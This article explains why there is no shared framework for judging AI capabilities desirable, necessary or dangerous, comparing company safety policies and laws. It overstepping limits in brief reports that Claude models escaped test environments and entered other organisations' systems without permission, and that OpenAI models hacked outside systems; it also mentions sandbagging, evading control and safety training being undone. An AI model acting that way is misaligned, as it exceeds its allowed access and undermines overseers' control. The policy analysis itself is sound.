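# Deciding which AI capabilities are desirable, necessary or dangerous: why there is no common framework

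## What a common framework for AI capabilities would be

An AI capability is something that an AI system can do under stated conditions, such as the tools it has, the instructions it receives and the time it may take. Examples are writing a working computer program and finding a security flaw in someone else's program. Companies that build AI systems, governments that regulate them and researchers who study them all judge which capabilities are worth having, which are necessary for some important goal, and which could lead to serious harm, but they use different lists, definitions and decision rules. A common framework would be a shared way of making these judgements, and as of December 2026 only parts of one exist.

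Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at a given time. One such model may draft a contract, repair software and answer questions about viruses, and its developer learns much of what it can do only by testing it.

### Testing, safeguards and company policies

Developers usually test frontier models before release, and many also test them during training and after release. Some tests resemble written exams. Others are practical exercises. On one cyber range, a practice network built to be attacked, AI agents attempt a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company, and testers record how far they get. A third kind, the uplift trial, compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. Uplift is how much a system improves someone's ability to do something, measured against a stated baseline. Anthropic ran uplift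 trials with novices when it assessed whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it released in 2025, could help someone make a biological weapon.

A careless test can make a model look weaker than it is, so testers try to bring out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. They don't always succeed. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including letting the model try a task several times and keeping the best attempt. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low (Anthropic, 2026).

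When testing reveals a worrying capability, the developer can add safeguards, which lower the chance of harm without removing the capability. Under the plan that Anthropic published that same month, staff would vet customers who needed looser restrictions. Smaller AI models would scan requests and answers in real time, slower and more thorough checks would follow, and a response team would deal with newly discovered ways around the filters. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters.

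A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, and by May 2026 was on the eighth version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have adopted similar policies. Most of these policies rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of capability, described in advance, that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. A threshold is based on a threat model, which describes how the capability could lead to a particular harm, including who would act and how. In one common threat model, a person with basic scientific training uses an AI model to produce a known pathogen.

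Governments took up the idea quickly. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. They agreed to set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". California, New York and the European Union have since written frontier AI rules that draw on the company frameworks.

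### Desirable, necessary, dangerous

People who argue about whether an AI system should have a capability may be claiming that it is desirable, necessary or dangerous. A desirable capability is worth having, a necessary one is required to reach some goal, and a dangerous one can lead to serious harm.

A capability can be desirable, necessary and dangerous at once. An AI system that can work alone for days is desirable, at least to its buyers, because many people would like to hand over a long task and come back to a finished result. Companies are building for that demand. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life, as Basu (2026) reported for the news site Axios in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

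It is also necessary for one of OpenAI's stated goals. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published eight days before the product launch, lists an automated AI researcher among the company's aims. Such a system would have to work for more than a few minutes at a time without a person steering it.

The ability to work independently for long periods is also dangerous. During the launch, Basu writes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A system that runs for days with nobody watching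 has more chances to do such things, and fewer people are in a position to stop it, though these incidents do not show that long independent work was the cause.

The claims rest on different grounds, so settling one does not settle the others. Whether a capability is desirable depends on whose interests count. Whether it is necessary depends entirely on the goal. Someone who does not want an automated AI researcher can accept that one would have to work alone for days without seeing that as a reason to build a system that can. Whether a capability is dangerous depends on who can use it, what they would do with it and how well their targets can defend themselves. Two people may therefore agree on everything a model did in testing and still disagree about whether it should be able to do it.

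Company policies deal mainly with danger. The research organisation METR compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and identified nine recurring elements, from thresholds to rules for updating the policy. None is a method for weighing benefits. Anthropic introduces its policy with the hope that AI will speed up science and improve health care, but the policy's thresholds concern harm.

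### Five things that people could share

"Common framework" can mean several things, and proposals for one often cover only some of them. Companies, governments and researchers could share:

1. the list of capabilities that need a verdict at all;
2. the definitions of those capabilities, so that the same words pick out the same abilities in two documents;
3. the scale of harm and benefit, which fixes how large a loss counts as severe and how large a gain counts for much;
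4. the point at which action is due;
5. the rule and the body that decide, meaning what has to happen at that point and who judges whether a model has reached it.

Agreeing on one of these does not mean agreeing on the rest. For example, two companies can both list cyberattacks as a risk and still disagree about how much damage would be too much.

Companies could share a common framework and still have different policies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a minimum that every company would meet and a shared procedure for measuring whether it has, with each company free to be stricter. Their main reason is competitive pressure. If outsiders cannot compare two companies' thresholds, a company with weak ones can claim to be as careful as its rivals, which gives the rivals a reason to relax theirs. Williams and Freund, however, argue that today's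 frameworks will not stay adequate as capabilities grow, and that the industry should not settle too early on one approach. That worry applies most to detailed rules about what to do. It is a weaker objection to shared definitions, since companies can hardly learn from one another's experiments if they cannot compare the results.

**The list** is the part closest to being common. Eleven of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025 cover biological or chemical weapons, and nearly as many cover cyberattacks in some form. Half cover the use of AI to speed up AI research. Beyond these three areas the lists diverge, and only some companies consider whether a model could copy itself across servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive its own developers. The overlap is also unstable. Two months after METR's comparison, Anthropic rewrote its policy, adding sabotage by AI systems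 as a category and dropping its references to cyber operations.

Agreement on **definitions** is much weaker, and experts complained about this early. In June 2024 a group of researchers proposed a system for the coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, which can serve both protective or productive ends and harmful ones. Developers and outside testers would report such capabilities to a central coordinator, who would alert the agencies and companies best placed to prepare defences before the news became public. To design the system, the researchers interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Many independently said that the existing definitions of dual-use or dangerous capabilities were too vague. The researchers considered this one of the firmest points of agreement they found.

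They did not publish a count of how many interviewees said so, and people who work on a problem professionally may be quicker than others to find fault with its terms. But texts from the time support the complaint. "Dual-use" had two meanings, since some American regulations used it for goods with both commercial and military applications, while other writers used it for anything that could both help and harm. The United States government's 2023 executive order on AI referred to "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health, and the researchers wanted future definitions to specify when a risk becomes serious. They also thought a company unsure what it had to disclose might report everything to avoid liability and overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little for fear that the law would not protect it if it disclosed something outside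 the definition.

Better drafting helps, but it is hard even inside one company. In February 2026 Anthropic set a threshold at AI that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. It could have meant that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would be twice as productive, which are quite different. In April Anthropic issued a new version clarifying that it meant the pace of improvement in capabilities.

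There is no shared **scale of harm**, even among those who have put numbers on it. California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An AI-assisted cyberattack that did $20 billion in damage would far exceed the states' threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI does not specify how many thousands of people it means or explicitly link its capability thresholds to the definition.

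Companies agree that there should be **a point at which action is due**, but each chooses its own. Anterola and colleagues describe a "fragmented threshold landscape", in which companies give little justification for their choices and often rely on private tests that outsiders cannot check. Some thresholds depend on what a model can do and others on how much extra harm it would cause, so the same model might exceed one company's threshold and not another's. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), many companies also don't make clear whether they are judging the model alone or the model as used by a particular kind of person, such as an expert attacker. Some companies never write down how much risk they will accept. Outsiders have to infer it from what the company does, such as restricting access to a model or delaying a release, as the November 2025 update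 to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out.

The new rules require companies to have thresholds but still let each company decide where to set them. California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies define their own measurable tiers of risk.

**The rule for deciding and the body that decides** are the least settled parts. Companies still mostly judge their own models by their own policies, which they can change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

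The heads of the leading companies do say they want a more collective approach. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three favoured independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the government's role in it. By September their companies were planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to monitor their models' capabilities, submit to outside audits and meet regularly to establish standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino notes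 that it created no new legal requirements.

The latest proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 and offered as a starting point for shared safety standards. It would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people and require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each successive capability threshold. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh on a document meant to open a discussion, but the safeguard requirement cannot be applied until someone specifies where the thresholds lie and what would count as sufficient.

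## What counts as a capability

To apply a capability threshold, people have to agree on what a model can do. This is hard because a model may have a capability only under certain conditions, or may seldom use it. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a web browser once in twenty attempts, and only when it has a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program. Its training also makes it refuse when an ordinary customer asks. Two people could both be right about the model and still disagree on whether it "can attack browsers", because they have different facts in mind.

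### Capability, propensity and performance

A propensity is how likely a system is to use a capability in a given way when nothing forces it to. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. They start from item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, in which the chance of success on a task depends on the test taker's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, b:

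P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and a determines how steeply it rises. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half, and more ability always raises it.

Propensities behave differently, because a system can have too much of one as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower limit, b₁, and an upper limit, b₂, and multiply two curves:

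P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

A is a scaling factor that brings the peak up to 1. The resulting curve is hill-shaped, with an ideal band in the middle. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth most on average, but both a reckless system and an overcautious one will fail to choose it. If b₂ goes to infinity, the second curve drops out and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

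On this account, a capability is a trait that never makes a system less likely to succeed at a task, however much of it the system has. More of a capability can still be harmful. Greater skill at attacking browsers, for example, doesn't make a model's attacks less likely to succeed, but it may well be dangerous for the people who use those browsers. In tests on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

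A test score depends on the mix of questions as much as on the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, and that this figure is little help in predicting whether it will solve any particular problem, even a very easy one. If a model has seen similar questions in training, its score will overstate its ability. Other tests understate a model's ability by bundling easy tasks together. A model that gets simple additions right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, though none of the sums is any harder.

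Scores also stop being informative once most models come close to the maximum. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the transcripts of such tests, the step-by-step records of what each model did, still contain signs of differences in capability. In some domains, these signs appeared in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar tasks. A single failed question does not show that the model lacks the ability, because the failure may reflect ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer.

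### Succeeding when it tries

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the most careful definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They think most AI researchers use a simpler one, by which a model can do something if it does so reliably under some set of conditions. But a model can be reliably right by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer will be correct even though the model has not added the numbers.

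The same thing happens in real tests. An earlier language model, BERT, scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers tested it on new examples where these rules gave wrong answers. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset they were using to test its grasp of cause and effect.

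Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. Roughly, a model can do something if there are circumstances in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. These circumstances include the prompt's wording and the method for choosing each word of the answer.

A model "tries" to do a task, and its output counts as an attempt, if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task. This need not imply a will or an intention. Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part test, in which changes to the input that matter for the task should change the output, and changes that don't matter should not. A model that is really adding will give a new answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model told to say 57 fails the first part. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may also answer 57, but it fails the second. To assess a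 capability, testers would run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and check whether the rest were reliably correct under any one set of conditions.

Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models much less likely to produce hate speech or instructions for weapons. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries to produce such content, and that when it does try, it succeeds about as often as before. A little further training can undo the effect, and some prompts get around it. A refusal is therefore evidence about a model's propensity, and a developer who relies on refusals has added a safeguard without removing the capability.

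Capabilities are easier to establish than to rule out. Succeeding under one set of conditions is enough to show that a model has a capability. If it fails under a hundred sets, it might still succeed under another that nobody has tried.

One objection concerns a model trained so well that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so under the definition it would have an ability that no prompt could bring out. Harding and Sharadin suggest adding a condition from work on human abilities, that some action that would produce the result must be practically available. For a language model, this depends on how probable the relevant words are, so someone has to decide how improbable they must be before the model no longer counts as having the ability.

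They acknowledge that the test for trying has limits too. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so testers have few harmless changes to make. The same behaviour may also have more than one explanation, especially if a model can hide its abilities during tests, so researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings.

"Reliably" is vague as well. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by a minimum probability of success within a fixed computing budget, but the minimum can be any number above zero and up to one, and the right number depends on the use. Harding and Sharadin note that for something like hate speech, a single success may be cause for concern. The model that can break into a browser once in twenty attempts would be too unreliable for a job that has to work the first time, but an attacker who can make fifty independent attempts with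 it, and can see which ones worked, has about a 92% chance of at least one success.

### The model, the system and the user

Harding and Sharadin treat the model as the trained mathematical function at its core, and everything around it as background conditions. They admit that this choice is largely a matter of convention. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, would instead evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because a bare model may perform quite unlike the product that people use. They acknowledge that counting the tools is a bit like deciding that someone has become more intelligent because they now have a calculator. For example, a system that can search the internet may pass a test of historical memory without remembering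 any history.

Whether to assess a model alone or together with its filter depends on the decision. If a filter blocked every harmful answer, Harding and Sharadin would say that the model keeps its general ability but that the system of model and filter lacks it. A company deciding whether to offer the system through its website needs to know what the two can do together. If it is worried that someone will steal the model, it needs to know what the model can do without the filter.

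The same ambiguity affects safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out priorities for AI safety research, following a conference with participants from eleven countries. It notes that a filter for questions about bioweapons belongs in one research area or another depending on whether the filter is counted as part of the system.

A capability can also belong to a user working with a model. An inexperienced programmer may be able to write malicious software with the help of a model that could not write it alone. Harding and Sharadin set this kind of ability aside for separate treatment, but it is what uplift trials measure, and for many threats it matters most. The statement "AI can make malware" could be about a model, a system or a person with access to either, and each claim would need different evidence.

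### The problem of grain

Even with the conditions fixed, people can describe the same behaviour in more or less detail. Suppose an AI agent reads a browser's code, finds an error in how it handles memory, and writes a program that uses the error to take over a user's computer. One could call this "cybersecurity", "finding software flaws" or "writing a working attack on a hardened browser", meaning a browser with several layers of defence.

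"Cybersecurity" also includes repairing flaws and detecting intruders, and hardly anyone would want AI systems to be bad at these tasks. Finding flaws is more ambiguous, since attackers and defenders both do it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at this for years. Among them are fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see what breaks. These tools are freely available and became a standard part of defence.

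Writing an attack is a separate capability from finding a flaw. A fuzzer can show that a browser crashes, but someone must then turn the crash into control of a well-protected machine. Defenders sometimes write such attacks to prove that a flaw is serious, but criminals can use the same programs. The argument from fuzzers is therefore good evidence that society can live with automated flaw-finding, but weaker evidence that it can live with automated attack-writing. People debating "AI and cybersecurity" can easily confuse the two.

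A capability can be described too narrowly. An attack on one version of one browser may stop working after the next update, and success with it may be weak evidence of success against other software. Harding and Sharadin note that most specific capabilities have no benchmark of their own, so people infer them from tests of more general ones. A detailed list makes each capability easier to judge, but it soon becomes very long and goes out of date. A broader list lasts longer but puts useful and harmful abilities under one heading.

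### Combining harmless abilities

Fine-grained lists can also miss dangers that come from combining abilities. To attack a browser, a model has to read code, keep track of a program's memory, run experiments and persist through many failures. None of these abilities looks alarming alone, and ordinary programmers want help with all of them.

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and add problem solving and social cognition as composite faculties that draw on several of the others. They argue that measuring each faculty separately does not show how well a system can use them together.

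The risk also depends on how abilities combine. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, facing a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is too low and the surplus in the third does not make up for it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares rules that differ in how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and so in how much the weakest ability determines the result.

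If a system's weakest ability determines whether it can do a task, it can suddenly become capable of a dangerous one. In Zhou and colleagues' example, raising only the second ability from 2 to 4 would be enough, and the improvement might look like routine progress. If stronger abilities can make up for weaker ones, the danger would grow more gradually and could come from progress on any of them. In either case, it would be unsafe to conclude that the whole system is acceptable because each ability had acceptable results when tested separately.

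Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the danger from an AI system acting on its own depends on its autonomy and its access to the outside world as well as its capability. They warn against treating these three factors as a universal checklist, since people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy.

### Can everyone use the same items?

These difficulties suggest an argument against any common classification of capabilities:

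1. People need a shared set of items before they can share a classification.
2. What the items are depends on the grain of description and the conditions of use.
3. There is no neutral way to choose the grain and the conditions.
4. Therefore, there is no neutral classification for everyone to share.

The need for shared items is hard to dispute, but people can use the same items without believing they are the best ones. After finding that researchers used "non-equivalent definitions" of basic terms, Song and colleagues printed a glossary, said they did not claim it was superior, and then agreed on research priorities.

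Recent attempts at a shared vocabulary also show that what counts as a capability depends on how finely it is described and under what conditions. The most official attempt is from the OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that also compares people's skills across countries. Its AI Capability Indicators, which more than 50 experts developed over five years, rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, creativity and vision. Each ability has a five-level scale, with a short description of what systems at each level can do accurately and consistently.

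Zhou and colleagues offer 18 scales, of which eleven cover cognitive abilities and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how much material it contains, which can make the task harder without requiring more reasoning. They had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on every scale, then used the ratings to build ability profiles for 15 models. The scales have no upper limit, so better models should not reach the top of them. A year later, Burnell and colleagues proposed ten faculties and suggested comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

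The three schemes overlap a good deal. All of them cover social understanding and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. But the OECD gives creativity its own scale, while Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list of faculties because it is difficult to isolate and measure objectively. Zhou and colleagues use five scales for knowledge, the OECD puts it on a single scale with learning and memory, and Burnell and colleagues treat it as part of memory.

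Choices about weighting can matter even more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes scoring a system's generality from 0 to 1. Half of the score comes from the average of the system's cognitive scores and half from its sensorimotor score, which covers sensing and movement. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would therefore get 0.5. This weighting might be reasonable for comparing robots but would be odd for comparing legal assistants.

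The claim that no choice is neutral is the most doubtful part of the argument. Zhou and colleagues used their scales to predict whether models would succeed on individual questions, including questions from unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, and did so better than standard methods. Scales that predict well on new material are not arbitrary. But these predictions were about success on test questions, and someone deciding who should have access to a model may need different scales. A weaker version of the claim therefore still holds, which is that no choice is best for every purpose, although some are better than others for a given purpose.

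People would then have to agree on a purpose and on who maintains the list. The OECD planned to release a full version of its indicators after gathering feedback and developing a procedure for updates. The ratings in the first release date from November 2024, two years before the strongest models of late 2026. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of artificial general intelligence, raises the related concern that in "Levels of AGI", an earlier Google DeepMind scheme, the choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and future revisions all remained tied to the company.

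None of this rules out a shared classification. Countries share a system of time zones without believing it is the only correct way to divide up the world. A more practical difficulty is that the most widely applicable scales have few items that anyone could judge desirable, necessary or dangerous. Nobody can say whether a high level of logical reasoning is dangerous without knowing what it will help someone do. Company policies list items that are easy to judge, such as cyberattacks, but those items already assume a particular route to harm.

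Researchers may be able to connect the two. In a later paper, the OECD maps its nine domains to the requirements of occupations and calculates how far current AI falls short of each. Researchers could rate the demands of harmful tasks in the same way, and Zhou and colleagues say their scales could be extended by regulators to traits that affect safety. Such ratings would help predict whether a model could carry out a browser attack, but would not show how much damage the attack would do.

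### The "normal technology" objection

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection, that focusing on capability directs attention to the wrong place. In an influential essay of April 2025, they argued that AI should be treated like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They restate the case in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). A long chain of events lies between a new capability and its effects on society, and benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and institutions have to adapt. Each step is a chance to shape the outcome. Many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them.

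The same model can be harmless behind a filter and dangerous without one. Narayanan adds, in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, that evaluations of models do not show whether products are useful. A framework that ranked models by raw ability alone would therefore predict both benefit and harm poorly.

The argument about slow adoption is stronger for jobs than for crime. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can try a new tool without waiting for approval. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their 2026 reply to Thompson (2026), *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By their account, Thompson agrees with them about the labour market but thinks that AI's unforeseen abilities make its risks unlike those of earlier technologies. For misuse, they argue separately that society can strengthen its defences through measures such as better software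 updates, rewards for people who report flaws, and screening of orders for synthetic biology.

The best reply is that good defences also depend on knowing what AI can do. A hospital's security team will set different priorities if attackers can automate the whole break-in rather than only the search for flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They plan to turn their project for evaluating AI agents into an early warning system for capability thresholds. They describe these thresholds as "necessary but not always sufficient conditions for impact".

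The incidents Anthropic reported in 2026 are also a problem for the claim that risks arise at deployment, because its models entered other organisations' systems from test environments. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these were failures of control, which is what they want people to work on. But the controls a test environment needs depend on what the model inside it might be able to do, so developers have to estimate that before they run the test.

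## What makes a capability dangerous: the published criteria compared

In May 2023, four months before any company had a frontier safety framework, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* set out an influential list of nine dangerous capabilities: cyberattacks, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, planning over long periods, developing AI, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings) and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself beyond its developer's control). Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind wrote the paper with co-authors who included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which may help explain why the companies' later lists resemble this one.

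Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a system as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it pursued harmful ends of its own. They defined extreme harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. Several of the capabilities they listed, such as long-term planning, are useful in ordinary work and become dangerous only in combination with others. Including them was acceptable in a research paper about what to test, but a company that promises safeguards for every capability on its list has a reason to keep the list short.

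### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a capability a "tracked category", with regular tests and prepared safeguards, only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The three current categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the April 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

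A risk is **plausible** if someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm. OpenAI notes that new kinds of risk may need substantial safeguards even if they have never harmed anyone. The risk of a novice making a known pathogen with a model's help meets the criterion, because experts understand the steps involved. The risk of a model copying itself, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown did not meet it, because OpenAI thought the threat models were still immature. The criterion works well for excluding idle speculation, but it also excludes real dangers that nobody has yet worked out in detail.

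To be **measurable**, a risk needs tests whose results closely track the potential for harm. Finding software flaws is a good candidate because testers can check whether an attack works, but nuclear weapons are not. OpenAI moved them to a lower tier of "research categories" because much of the relevant expertise is secret and it cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Those barriers are a reason to think the risk is smaller, but the secrecy suggests only that OpenAI is badly placed to assess it. The lower tier also includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and which becomes harder to measure as models get better at it.

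OpenAI counts a harm as **severe** only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. This excludes a great deal of crime. If scammers used AI to take $1,000 from each of a million people, the total would be $1 billion, less than a hundredth of the financial threshold. The company says its other safety work covers harms below this level.

The **net new** criterion excludes outcomes that people could already bring about without frontier AI, for example with the tools available in 2021. But OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if its scale, its cost or the type of person responsible is new. Trained chemists have been able to make nerve agents for decades, so "someone makes a nerve agent" would fail the test, but "someone with a basic technical background makes a nerve agent" might pass it. Many capabilities could similarly pass or fail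 depending on how one describes the outcome.

Finally, the harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people would feel it immediately or that nothing feasible could prevent it once the process had begun. An engineered pandemic qualifies, but a gradual loss of trust in the news probably does not, at least while there is still time to act. Slow harms can qualify if they are impossible to remedy, but someone would have to show this in advance, which is hard for a social change that has barely started.

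Since a capability has to pass all five tests, the criteria together favour sudden catastrophes that testers can simulate. AI self-improvement fits them least well. Faster research isn't a harm in itself, but OpenAI worries that new capabilities could arrive faster than people can oversee them. It calls the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. But the abilities to work alone for long periods and to undermine safeguards are also worrying mainly because of what they make possible, and OpenAI left both in the lower tier. Its reasons included the state of the threat models, but the five criteria seem to leave a lot to judgement.

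OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each category of capability it tracks. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing kind of risk and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

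### Seven documents compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no equivalent list of criteria. It sets four thresholds and defines catastrophic risk in general terms. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, describes "critical capability levels" for severe harm. Since April 2026 it has also had lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe.

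Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines as early warnings. It calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release when a model crosses a yellow line, and for suspending development or deployment when a model crosses a red line.

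California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and the way it comes about. The model must contribute materially to the harm in a single incident, and it must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
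- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from information already publicly available in a similar form. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now closely follows California's definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 instead used the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 people.

The European Union uses a broader criterion. Its AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, which names four such risks that every signatory must assess.

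| Document | What it covers | Size of harm that counts | How it words the line, for biological weapons where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats |
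| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Existential threats or destabilised global systems; for novel weapons, harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy weapons |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "Severe", with no figure | Uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
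| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Areas tested include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and self-replication | Harm judged intolerable | A red line for intolerable risk, with a yellow line before it |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | Significantly lower barriers for malicious actors, or greater impact; companies set their own tiers |
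| California, SB 53 | The three routes listed above | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as California | The same as California | Much the same as California |

### The same danger in different words

All seven documents cover biological weapons, but their thresholds differ. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it enables a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known threat. Anthropic's threshold involves similar people, such as those with undergraduate science degrees, but they must be able to deploy the weapon as well as create or obtain it. A model that could guide a biology graduate through growing a pathogen, but not through spreading it, might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold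 and not Anthropic's.

Google's threshold depends on expected harm, which combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. This is a sensible way to think about risk, but it makes the threshold harder to apply, because testers must estimate how many people would attempt an attack as well as what the model can teach them. The same model could cross the threshold one year and not the next because there were fewer would-be attackers.

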